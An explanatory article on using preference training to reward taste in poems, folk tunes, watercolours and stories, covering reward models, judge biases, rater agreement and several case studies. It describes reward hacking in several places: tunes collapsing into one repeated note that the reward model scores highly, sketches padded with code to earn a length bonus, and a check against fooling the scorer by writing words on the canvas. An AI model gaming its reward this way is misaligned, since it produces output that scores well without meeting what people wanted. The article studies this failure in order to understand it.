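# Taste, creativity and prose style as reward signals in preference training

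## How preference training turns a judgement into a number

Preference training is a family of methods for adjusting a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, so that it produces more of what judges prefer when they compare its outputs. Before this stage, a model has learned only to continue text by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, from the words before it. Good and bad prose count equally in that earlier training. Preference training adds information about which of two texts somebody prefers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which ChatGPT made famous. Researchers developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts.

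The method suits writing because nobody has to define good writing first. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different commercial model, and asks which is better. There is no answer key, but most readers can still pick one, and picking is far easier than writing a third poem that beats both. The RLHF Book, the course textbook, describes this stage of training as largely about style. If taste can enter a model through a reward, it is most likely to do so at this stage.

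### From a comparison to a score

The standard method comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to supply the judgements. The contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, uses no reward. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. Each pair in a ranking gives a comparison of the form "A is better than B", so ranking four outputs gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

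A comparison is not yet a reward signal, which has to be a number that training can raise. The reward model closes that gap. It is itself a language model, but OpenAI removed the layer that produces next-word probabilities and had the model output a single score, r, for each text. To tie scores to choices, the researchers used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

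P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing through by exp(r(A)) shows that only the gap between the scores matters:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two texts have equal scores, the formula predicts that 50% of judges will choose each one. It predicts that 73% will choose the higher-scoring text when the gap is 1 point, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the chosen text. It is 0.31 if the reward model scored the chosen text one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored the chosen text one point lower.

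Only the gaps between scores matter, so the scores have no natural zero. OpenAI shifted its scale so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0, but it could have chosen any other zero point. A high score therefore means "better than the other texts in the data", which may all have been poor. The 73% could mean that every judge wavers and picks A about three times in four, or that 73% of judges always pick A and 27% always pick B. The formula assigns the same gap in both cases.

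A drawback of the single scale is that the reward model has to combine a reader's different reactions into one number. A reader who likes the rhythm of one poem and the ending of the other still gives only one verdict. Lambert writes that the number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used.

### Training the model on the score

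The model under training is the policy. It writes texts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring texts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which does this in small, bounded steps. Score alone would be a dangerous target, so the objective includes a charge for straying from the reference model, a copy of the model as it was before preference training:

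maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the text, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over texts that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours texts that the reference model would seldom produce. β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep it near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Far from that kind of text, the scores lose their meaning, and the policy can raise them in ways that no reader would welcome, which is called reward hacking.

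This objective has a known exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as follows:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Under the best policy, each text's probability is its probability under the old model, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(x). Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one.

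Suppose the reference model would write two endings for a story equally often, and 73% of judges prefer the first, so that it scores one point higher. With β at 1, the ideal policy writes the first ending 2.7 times as often as the second, or 73% of the time when it writes one of the two, which matches the division among the judges. With β at 0.5, the share rises to 88%. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to one, so the second ending almost disappears even though more than a quarter of the judges preferred it. This is one way preference training can reduce variety. Real training stops short of the ideal solution but moves the policy in that direction.

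The reference model's probability stays in the formula as a factor, so preference training reweights what the model could already write. A style that the reference model produces a million times less often than its usual one must score about 13.8β points higher to become equally likely, which is achievable when β is small. A text that the reference model could never produce keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

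### Shortcuts and substitute judges

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z is practically impossible to compute, but it is the same for both texts in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. The resulting formula gives the probability of each human choice, with the policy as the only unknown. Training then works directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected one without generating new text. DPO simplifies the procedure but keeps the same assumptions about judges and their preferences.

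Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the reward but changes how training uses it. PPO needs a second network to estimate the expected score for a given prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped that network and had the policy write a group of answers to each prompt, 64 in that work. Each answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four stories with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have an average of 3 and receive advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Training makes stories with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.05 would give exactly the same advantages. This hardly matters for sums, where answers are right or wrong, but when small differences in a prose judge's scores are mostly noise, four nearly equal stories change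 the policy as much as four very unequal ones.

The judge can also be an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to rate or compare texts without being trained for the task. A generative reward model is trained to judge and writes an assessment before its verdict, while an ordinary reward model only outputs a score. Both LLM judges and generative reward models can use a rubric, a list of criteria such as "the dialogue distinguishes the characters", which they mark one at a time. A rubric shows the standard being applied, but somebody still has to choose the criteria and decide how much weight to give each one.

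Machine judges have biases that have little to do with the texts, such as a tendency to favour an answer for its position or length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of a model for mathematical and other reasoning, describes precautions against both. To build a reward model for helpfulness, the company had an earlier model of its own compare each pair of answers four times in random order, then balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. Position bias can be large. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a study of graphic design from two companies in that business, showed pairs of images to six openly available models in both orders. Depending on the model, the judge chose the same position after the swap, and therefore a different image, in 44% to 87% of pairs.

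### Why mathematics and code are easier

DeepSeek avoided judges where it could. For mathematics, its training program compared the final answer with the known one, and for code, it ran the submitted program against prepared test cases. Trained with these rewards and an equally weighted one for format, an early version of R1 went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company left learned reward models out of this work because they invite reward hacking under long training. The company did use them for general requests, where it had no automatic check, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage, because more steps risked reward hacking.

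A checker can also be faulty, because test cases have gaps that can let an incorrect program pass. But a person can point to the wrong result and repair the test, because what the program should have done is a matter of fact.

Code can check some features of writing. Lambert gives the example of a request to describe the ocean entirely in lower case, where a line of code can determine which of two answers complied. Code can also count the lines of a sonnet. But a judge has to decide whether the sonnet is good, so the reward for quality can be no more consistent than the judgements it is based on.

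### How often judges agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, give or take 1.5 points. A second group, whom OpenAI had not screened and who supplied no training data, agreed on 77.3%. Random choices would produce 50% agreement. In earlier work on summaries, the researchers themselves agreed with each other 73% of the time.

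These figures limit how well any reward model can score. Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of pairs on which the reward model picks the text that the human labeller preferred. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a label from only one contractor, so even a reward model that always picked the majority's choice would be marked wrong whenever that contractor was in the minority.

How often that would happen depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If all pairs are equally hard and each labeller sides with the majority with probability p, two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 72.6% then puts p, which is also the best possible accuracy, at about 84%. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel planning, uses the same reasoning for a task with three possible answers, where annotators agreed 71.7% of the time, and also gets 84%. If instead some pairs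 are obvious to everyone and the rest are toss-ups, agreement of 72.6% means that about 45% of pairs are obvious, and the best possible accuracy is only 73%. Any other spread of disagreement gives a best possible accuracy between 73% and 84%.

OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers who supplied their training data, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. These agreement rates don't show whether the models had almost nothing left to learn or could have improved by more than ten percentage points.

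Agreement on literary merit alone is probably lower. InstructGPT's labellers compared answers to all sorts of requests, and some of those answers ignored the instruction or made up facts, which two careful people will both notice. The design study allows a rough check. Zhu and colleagues had ten professional designers, in two panels of five, rank images from four generators. The published rank correlations imply that two designers on the same panel agreed on about 58% of pairs. Agreement was 61% on whether the lettering matched the request and 55% on colour harmony, close to the 50% expected by chance. The study used images rather than prose, and the panels were small, but this ordering is consistent with agreement falling when less of the question can be checked.

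When raters disagree about taste, the kind of disagreement matters more than the amount. They may be careless, vary individually around a roughly shared order, or belong to camps that want different things. A reward model trained on the pooled labels works well if there is a shared order, but if there are camps, it learns the larger camp's taste and treats the smaller camp's as error. Zhu and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by looking for cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They found cycles for 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings, and concluded that the designers had a weak common order and no camps. But the test can't rule out camps, because if three designers shared one taste and two shared another, the three would win every vote and there would be no cycles. On each panel, one designer was also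 repeatedly in the pair that disagreed most, which could be a sign of inattention or of a consistent minority taste.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI describe their labellers as mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, doing paid work under the researchers' instructions. The researchers do not claim to have captured human preference in general, and they doubt that one system can match everyone's preferences at once.

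### Three meanings of taste

In ordinary speech, "taste" can mean what a person likes, the standard on which practised critics converge, or the ability to notice differences that other people miss. A person can have any one of these without the others, and a click on "A is better" does not record which of them produced it.

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume held that beauty is a sentiment in the mind of the person who looks or reads. He accepted much of the variety in what people enjoy. For example, a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. But he still thought some judgements were better than others. His standard was the joint verdict of critics who have good sense and delicate feeling, are practised, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. An old objection is that this is circular, because we seem to recognise good critics by their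 admiration for good works. Anyone who hires experts to label training data has the same difficulty in choosing them.

Hume illustrated the ability to notice with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at them. When the cask is empty, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The key confirms that both men noticed something real, but it leaves open whether the wine was worth drinking. This kind of discernment is the part of taste that comes closest to having right answers, and an experimenter can test for it, for instance by swapping the order of two texts or spoiling a line in one of them.

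In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant distinguished calling something agreeable from calling it beautiful. Someone who says that Canary wine is agreeable will accept the correction "agreeable to me", but someone who calls a poem beautiful demands that other people agree, without predicting that they will. For Kant, a young poet may stand by his verses even when the public and his friends dislike them, and the number of people who disagree with him does not prove him wrong.

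The Bradley-Terry formula estimates how many judges will choose one text over another. If it gives a text 73%, that doesn't show whether the other 27% of judges should have chosen it too. A reader may prefer a thriller and still think *Middlemarch* is the better book, so her label depends on whether she is asked which she prefers or which is better written. A reward model can fit either label equally well, so what it learns about taste depends on whom its makers ask and how they word the question.

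## One maker's own ratings as the reward: poems and watercolours

If one person supplies every rating, a reward model does not have to average over people with different tastes, and that person can judge at the end whether the output improved. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who had already trained language models on verse and folk music, tried this in the winter of 2019. Surya Narreddi, a designer in Brooklyn, tried it with watercolours in 2026.

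### Forty hours of folk tunes

In September 2019 OpenAI released the code for an early version of preference training, built around its language model GPT-2. Branwen adapted it to run on two graphics cards at home and described the result in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. He began with poems but gave them up after a few rounds. Most of the samples were modernist free verse, and because they had no metre or rhyme, he had to judge them largely by meaning. The faults also differed from poem to poem, and he doubted that a reward model could learn from his verdicts alone what was wrong with each one. He switched to folk tunes in ABC notation, which writes music as letters, so all his figures are for tunes.

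His rating script played about ten seconds of each of two tunes, slightly faster than normal, and he pressed a key for the first, the second or a tie. The code had no way to record a tie, so he entered each one as two ratings, with each tune winning once. He managed about 200 ratings an hour before he needed a break. He could do nothing else while rating, not even read, because he would forget the first tune before the second had finished. By January 2020 he had spent more than 40 hours recording 7,429 ratings, on slightly fewer pairs because each tie counted twice.

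Branwen trained in about 23 rounds. In each round he retrained the reward model on all the ratings so far, ran PPO against it for up to a day, and rated new samples from the resulting policy. An early fault came from OpenAI's code, which was written for English prose and gave a fixed score of −1 to any text without a full stop near the beginning. ABC tunes seldom contain full stops, so every tune scored −1 and the policy had nothing to learn from until he found the rule and removed it.

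After that the runs kept collapsing. The reward rose for a while before the policy began to write the same few notes over and over. One late sample, titled "Jenny", is almost entirely one short note, repeated. The reward model scored such tunes highly, though listeners would not choose them. Branwen added the repeated patterns to a blacklist that made them lose automatically, and the next run collapsed into a slightly more complicated repetition. He had weakened the KL penalty from 0.15 to 0.02 because it seemed to keep the policy from exploring. When he strengthened it again, the runs still collapsed, but later and more suddenly.

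He stopped the final run before it collapsed and compared the trained model's tunes with those of the model before preference training, without knowing which was which. He preferred the trained model's tune in 93 of 210 pairs (44%, although his page gives 46%). The result is close enough to half that the training may have made no difference, but it rules out a large improvement. By contrast, cleaning stray spaces out of the training data had improved the tunes at once.

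Branwen suspects that he had too few ratings, since some of OpenAI's tasks had needed up to 60,000. His pairs were also less informative, because he compared unrelated tunes, whereas OpenAI often compared two continuations of the same opening, which made it clearer what a verdict was about. Only 29% of his 25,508 pairs came from his own listening, and the rest were automatic verdicts on broken and blacklisted tunes. He thinks the reward model may therefore have learned about faulty notation instead of music. The settings could also have been wrong, and he never searched them systematically. His experiment is good evidence that a small model could not learn a taste from 7,000 comparisons in this way, but it provides little evidence about larger models.

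### Watercolours written as programs

Narreddi's project avoids much of the learning that Branwen's failed at, because it starts with a judge that can already recognise a watercolour. In *Training AI to Paint with Code*, Narreddi (2026) describes how he, Cameron Franz and Alex Wang trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an openly available language model, to paint flowers by writing programs. Narreddi wanted pictures that a person could change by editing the code instead of writing another prompt.

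Each training step starts with a prompt such as "draw a peach hibiscus in watercolour". The policy responds with a complete JavaScript program, or sketch, that calls p5.brush, a drawing library that simulates how pigment bleeds and how paper absorbs it. A web browser runs the sketch and saves the picture. A separate judge model compares the picture with two paintings chosen at random from a pool that Narreddi had rated by hand, picking the better hibiscus watercolour each time. The share of comparisons that the new picture wins is the main part of the sketch's reward. GRPO then updates the policy using the rewards of all the sketches for that prompt, but the policy never receives the pictures themselves.

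The team's first reward, which had no pool, added up nine signals: two checks on the code, a bonus for length, a preference model called HPSv3, a rating for following the prompt, and four ratings for recognisability, aesthetics, technique and depth. The reward rose to about 0.65 and stopped, and every picture showed the same flat, clip-art flower with five rounded petals.

Narreddi found the reason by looking at each signal separately. The four quality ratings and the rating for following the prompt correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.95, so 48% of the reward measured nearly the same thing five times. Another 32% was a bonus for code length, which every sketch earned in full by step 30. GRPO only rewards differences within a group, so from then on the bonus gave the model nothing to learn from. A sketch could also reach 0.65 with only 40% of the marks available for the picture of the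 flower, because full marks for length and the two code checks already gave it 0.42.

Narreddi describes the difficulty of choosing criteria: "Too rigid, and the model converges. Too loose, and the model drifts." His example of convergence is the clip-art flower. When several judges mark a fixed list of qualities, a plain, recognisable flower can satisfy them all tolerably well, while a more adventurous picture risks losing marks from every judge. If the criteria are loose enough for a judge to decide what "beautiful" means, the policy can drift towards that judge's preferences and away from the style the maker had in mind.

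He solved this by asking a loose question about fixed examples. He rated 1,664 generated images one at a time as "love", "okay" or "nope", and gave 117 of them a "love". The judge now chose between two paintings instead of giving marks out of ten, which had bunched near zero. The new reward weighted these comparisons at 0.60, HPSv3 at 0.30, and checks on the code and its length at 0.05 each.

Narreddi reports that the next run reached the old plateau of 0.65 three times faster and kept climbing, but the reward had changed, so the two runs' scores are not directly comparable. The change in sketch length is easier to interpret. Sketches shrank from 13,500 tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) to under 2,000, which means much of the earlier code was there to earn a reward unrelated to painting. But the team made several changes at once, including tripling the weight on HPSv3, so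 we can't tell from this run how much of the improvement came from Narreddi's ratings.

### The open version, term by term

Narreddi had not released his code or models when an engineer rebuilt the project for *Training a coding model to paint watercolours* (2026), an article from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models and datasets. The engineer published every part of his version and kept Narreddi's reward weights. The table shows the reward calculation for one painting, using invented marks.

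| Term | Weight | What earns it | Example mark | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise style judge | 0.60 | Winning comparisons with paintings from the pool | 5 of 8, or 0.625 | 0.375 |
| HPSv3 | 0.30 | A high prediction of how much people would like the picture | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| Gate | 0.05 | Code that runs, uses the library, lays down paint and does not cheat | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| Length | 0.05 | Longer code, up to a point | 0.80 | 0.040 |
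| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.675 |

In the example, the judge compares the painting with four references, each in both orders to offset position bias, making eight comparisons. One more win would add 0.075 to the reward, as much as a 0.25 rise in the painting's HPSv3 score.

The policy wrote eight sketches for each step. The Hugging Face engineer removed GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, because a single rejected sketch was weakening the signal from all the others. If seven sketches have evenly spaced scores from 0.60 to 0.72, the best is 3 standard deviations above the worst. Adding one rejected sketch that scores zero shrinks that gap to about half a standard deviation, so training hardly distinguishes a good sketch from a mediocre one.

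He spent a long time on runs in which the reward did not rise. He tried a different pool, removed noise from the rendering and switched off the style judge, but none of it helped. The main fault was a learning rate that was too low, so each update changed the model too little. Training on somebody's taste may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the taste. Branwen had also been left with doubts about his own learning rate.

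Once the training worked, the engineer compared three ways of weighting the style judge against HPSv3. Rewards in different rows are not on the same scale, because each run used a different weighting.

| Run | Style judge | HPSv3 | Steps | Mean reward, first third | Mean reward, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 only | 0 | 0.90 | 60 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Mostly HPSv3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 110 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
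| Mostly style judge | 0.60 | 0.30 | 110 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

In all three runs the policy first learned to stop producing failures such as nearly blank canvases and shapeless washes. In the run led by the style judge, the number of paintings scoring below 0.3 fell from 99 in the first third to 16 in the last. With HPSv3 alone, three quarters of the gain came from failures becoming rarer. Improvement among the good paintings added only 0.03 to the mean, compared with 0.12 in the run led by the style judge and 0.16 in the run that gave HPSv3 most of the weight. Improvement here means a higher score on the run's own reward, but the share of the canvas covered by paint also roughly doubled in the latter two runs and barely changed with HPSv3 alone. A recognisable flower was enough to score well on HPSv3, whereas the pool still contained paintings that the policy had yet to beat.

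The policies also ignored part of the prompt, which asked for 15 to 30 filled shapes. The average painting had between seven and nine. The number of shapes had almost no correlation with the reward, so training did not push the policy to follow the instruction. The gate was included because a policy can also get a higher score by fooling the scorer, for instance by writing words on the canvas.

The Hugging Face article also reports errors in the reward that were unrelated to the paintings. When a picture took too long to render or a scorer failed to return a score, the sketch received zero. This happened to about 1.5% of sketches overall and 5.2% in the worst run, until the engineer excluded them. The score also depended on which references a painting was compared with. In one run the reward fell by half a point from step 11 to step 12, although the engineer thought the two sets of paintings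 looked close in quality. The reward fell mostly because the later paintings were compared with the hardest references of the run.

Within each run, the paintings came to look like repeated takes of the same flower. The run on HPSv3 alone lost the most variety, even though it was the shortest, and most of its paintings ended up using the same colours. The engineer found the run led by the style judge the most varied and interesting.

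### Scores for popular taste in pictures

HPSv3 learned from a large number of people's choices between images, so it reflects an average taste. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used an older score of this kind, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, to reward a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. The predictor had learned from 176,000 human ratings of images on a scale of 1 to 10. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) adjusted the generator by following the score's gradient, a shortcut close to one that Branwen had proposed for text. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, later examined which images the predictor scores highly. It gave 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high quality, to 208 of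 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, but to one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. None of 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6. The ratings had come mainly from English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of four image scorers, highlights the earlier team's remark that the predictor comes closer to measuring photorealism than beauty. A generator trained too far on this score will tend to lose abstraction and gain realistic streets and faces, whatever its users wanted. The watercolours produced by training on HPSv3 alone, with their shared colours, show a similar loss on a small scale.

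### What one person's taste settles

Using a single rater avoids the problem of raters splitting into camps, and anyone who dislikes the result knows whose choices to question. The target is also easy to change, because another artist could replace the pool without changing the rest of the program.

It is less clear how much of the maker's taste the trained model learns. Branwen's reward model had to learn everything from his verdicts, and at his pace 60,000 of them would have taken 300 hours. The watercolour projects needed far fewer ratings because a general vision model does the judging, but its own standard for a good watercolour also affects the results. It compares each new painting with paintings selected using Narreddi's ratings and decides whether the new one is better. Narreddi says the next step, which the team did not reach, is to train a small reward model on the ratings themselves.

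The gap is wider in the Hugging Face version. Its pool holds 178 paintings that the engineer graded "love" or "okay". The judge draws two references from each grade, and a win counts the same against either, so the reward doesn't reflect his preference for the paintings he loved. It does reflect his choice of paintings for the pool, along with a written description that asks the judge to look for bleeds, translucent washes and soft edges. Much of the style comes from the prompt and the library. The prompt allowed only ten of the library's 47 functions. Those ten can paint only filled shapes, and the library adds the bleed.

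The engineer could also express preferences only among the paintings in the pool. Four language models produced all 178 of them, working from photographs of hibiscus flowers and revising over three rounds with comments from a vision model. He used no human work because too few human paintings made with this library have their code available.

One person's taste may also be inconsistent. Branwen's script used each tune only once, so we can't tell from his ratings whether he would have made the same choice on another day. A tired listener in the fortieth hour may well choose differently from a fresh one. The Hugging Face engineer says he has yet to try scoring the same image twice to see how consistent the style judge is.

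Branwen's blind test is still the best check on either approach, because the person whose taste supplied the reward judged whether he preferred the result. The Hugging Face engineer gives an opinion on each run and invites readers to browse the gallery, but he reports no blind comparison with the untrained model. His rising reward shows that the policy learned to win the comparisons, but reward can rise without the work improving, as Branwen's did shortly before his tunes turned into one repeated note.

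A lack of variety is harder to fix with better ratings. Branwen pointed out that the reward doesn't take earlier outputs into account, so a policy that has found one high-scoring tune loses no reward by repeating it. Likewise, a maker may love twenty watercolours partly because they differ, but the reward scores each new one on its own, even if the policy has painted it a hundred times before. The Hugging Face engineer expects a more varied pool to give more varied paintings. It might help, but if one style beat most of the pool, the policy would still earn the highest average reward by painting in that style every time.

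## Reward models tested on upvoted stories and on matched pairs

When the ratings come from a crowd, no single person can judge whether the training worked, so researchers hold back some of the crowd's choices and count how often the reward model predicts them. Three teams have built such tests for creative writing. Their published scores range from below chance to 82% and depend heavily on how each team chose and labelled its texts.

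### Turning upvotes into labels

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, one user posts a premise, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the stories they like. The forum has collected more than a million stories. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) paired stories written for the same prompt and labelled the story with more upvotes in each pair as better.

Raw upvote counts would have made poor labels because a story posted earlier has had longer to collect votes. The team therefore kept a pair only if the winner was posted after the loser, and so got more votes in less time. It also dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens, and pairs whose upvote counts differed by less than 25%.

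In the pairs that remained, the longer story won 65% of the time, so a reward model could have scored well by measuring length. The team sorted the pairs into 100 bins by the difference in length, then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. That left 43,827 training pairs, all from before 2023, and 2,480 test pairs from later.

Both rules made a large difference. When the team trained a small reward model without the timing rule, its accuracy on the test pairs levelled off at 65%. With the timing rule but no balancing for length, accuracy levelled off at 70%, and the model chose the longer story in most pairs. Both of these training sets had at least nine times as many pairs as the final one.

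### What votes measure besides quality

The labels do not record how close the vote was. A story with 14 upvotes gets the same label against one with 10 as a story with 3,000 would, and many of the losing stories have counts near the minimum of 10. If 24 readers each chose between two stories by tossing a coin, one story would lead by 14 to 10 or more about 54% of the time. Reddit's voters don't choose between pairs, but the calculation suggests that a narrow lead means little.

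Votes also depend on things other than a story's merit. Fein and colleagues list social dynamics, the time of posting, the author's reputation and the story's humour. The votes also come only from people who visit a forum for short fiction written quickly to a prompt.

The researchers read 50 pairs to see what these readers liked. Winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. One prompt asked for a story of at most 50 words with a twist ending. In the winning story, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then reaches for the shampoo. Losing stories tended to be dry or hard to follow, for instance because they introduced too many characters. Grammatical mistakes seldom determined which story won.

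The team also had a program reduce the differences between stories to 32 features, which a language model then described in words. A simple formula using those features correctly predicted 61.2% of held-out labels. Stories scored higher if they showed a character's inner thoughts, referred to their own storytelling or had witty or darkly funny dialogue. Long explanations of an invented world lowered the score, as did sustained first-person narration, which had the largest weight of any feature. Fein and colleagues take the features as evidence that the votes reflect writing quality. The features do describe the text rather than the author's popularity, but a dislike of first-person narration looks more like the habit of one readership than a standard critics would agree on.

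### From 78% on Reddit's stories to 56% on new ones

Fein and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on the pairs. One scores each story separately, as OpenAI's reward model did for InstructGPT. The other takes both stories together and outputs A or B. The best version of each correctly predicted 78% of the test labels.

They compared these with ten general language models used as judges. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, reached 73%. GPT-4.1 reached 70% and the open model Llama-3.1-8B only 58%, although a Llama model of the same size reached 78% after the team trained it on the votes. With 2,480 test pairs, the margin of error is under two points, so the trained models' lead is not due to chance.

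The trained models' lead shows that votes on this forum follow a pattern that a model can learn. It is harder to tell whether that pattern reflects quality or local custom, because the trained models were trained on tens of thousands of the forum's verdicts and the judges were not. To try to even this out, the team wrote six prompts for the judges, three of which asked them to predict Reddit's votes instead of assessing quality, and used whichever prompt worked best for each family of models.

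A reward signal has to work on text a model has just written, so the team ran a second test. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. Then 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain compared the highest-ranked story for each prompt with the lowest-ranked one, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They preferred the highest-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

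That is a small preference for a comparison between the best and worst of 64, equivalent to a gap of about a quarter of a point on the Bradley-Terry scale. The estimate is also quite uncertain. Its standard error would be a little over two percentage points if all the verdicts were independent, but they cover only 40 pairs of stories, so it is larger.

Part of the fall from 78% to 56.4% comes from a change in what the team measured. The 78% is agreement with the combined vote of many readers, while the 56.4% is agreement with individual readers, who disagree among themselves. If readers split 56 to 44 on every pair, a reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would score 56%. If they split 75 to 25, a model that scored 56.4% would have picked the majority's favourite on only about 63% of pairs.

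The texts and the readers changed too. The reward model was trained on human stories, which vary more than 64 answers from two closely related models. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 stories also tends to select one that the reward model overrates. And paid crowd workers may have different tastes from Reddit's volunteers. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered.

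Other tests suggest that the reward model does not generalize well. Fein and colleagues ran it on five public sets of writing comparisons, most involving machine-written drafts and edits. It scored between 47% and 54% on four sets and 67% on the fifth. It might still be useful for predicting votes on r/WritingPrompts, but a developer who used it to reward machine-written prose would be relying on an accuracy close to the 56%.

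### How comparing human with machine stories taught a shortcut

One response to this problem is to include machine-written stories in the training pairs. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this for StoryReward, a reward model trained on 93,729 pairs. They took human stories from r/WritingPrompts and Douban, a Chinese literary and social site, and began by pairing them with machine-written stories for the same premises and labeling the human story in each pair as better.

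The reward model trained this way scored below 30% on StoryRMB, the team's benchmark, in which a reward model must pick the best of four stories and guessing gives 25%. Xia and colleagues think the model found a shortcut, because human and machine prose differ in so many superficial ways that it could tell them apart during training without learning anything about plot or character.

The score suggests that the shortcut was even narrower than that. In 509 of the benchmark's 1,133 sets, the correct answer is the only human story among the four. A reward model that could always recognise human writing would get all of those right and a quarter of the rest by luck, scoring about 59%. This one scored half that, so it had probably learned quirks of its training texts that other human and machine stories do not share.

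The team's remedy, called human-guided continuation, has language models write both stories in a pair. One model rewrites and extends material from a real human story, and another writes without that material. In the example prompts, the guided model gets the title and the human author's opening, while the unguided one gets only the title. The guided story is treated as the better one. Because both stories are machine-written, a reward model can no longer pick the better one just by telling human text from machine text.

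But no reader compared the two stories in most of these pairs. The labels depend on the assumption that human guidance produces a better story, which Xia and colleagues checked on 20 of roughly 10,000 pairs. Even if all 20 had supported it, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of wrong labels would be 14%, or about 1,400 pairs. A sample of 20 is enough to test whether the assumption holds more often than not, but too small to establish that the labels are accurate.

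The other labels have similar weaknesses. About 30,000 pairs set a human story against a machine's rewrite of it. The team assumed the original was better and again checked this on 20 samples. Some rewrite prompts call for deliberate changes, such as a different final scene. Others call for more poetic narration or added inner conflict, and the results are still labelled as worse. That may be a sensible judgment of machine-made poetry, but it came from the researchers rather than from readers.

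Roughly half the pairs contain two machine-written stories, labeled either by another language model's choice or by the rule that the larger model's story is better. Only about 6,000 pairs, around 6%, compare two human-written stories by how many people read them. The stories in these pairs had no shared premise, so GPT-4o invented one that could have led to both.

The best version of StoryReward, built on the open model Qwen3-8B, scored 75.0% on StoryRMB, compared with 53.5% for Qwen3-8B itself and 66.3% for GPT-4o, the best of the other models. To find out which training pairs mattered, Xia and colleagues replaced one kind at a time with an equal number of pairs in which a larger model's story beat a smaller one's. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points without the rewrites, 2.2 without the guided continuations and 1.1 without the pairs based on readership. The last drop is within the error of a test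 this size, so the only labels that came directly from readers' behaviour made no clear difference, though they were also the fewest.

In another test by Xia and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B generated 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and annotators ranked them. When StoryReward and another reward model each selected one story as the best, StoryReward's selection was the worse of the two in fewer than 30% of cases. This best-of-n result is more encouraging than LitBench's 56%, but it compares StoryReward with weaker reward models, not with chance.

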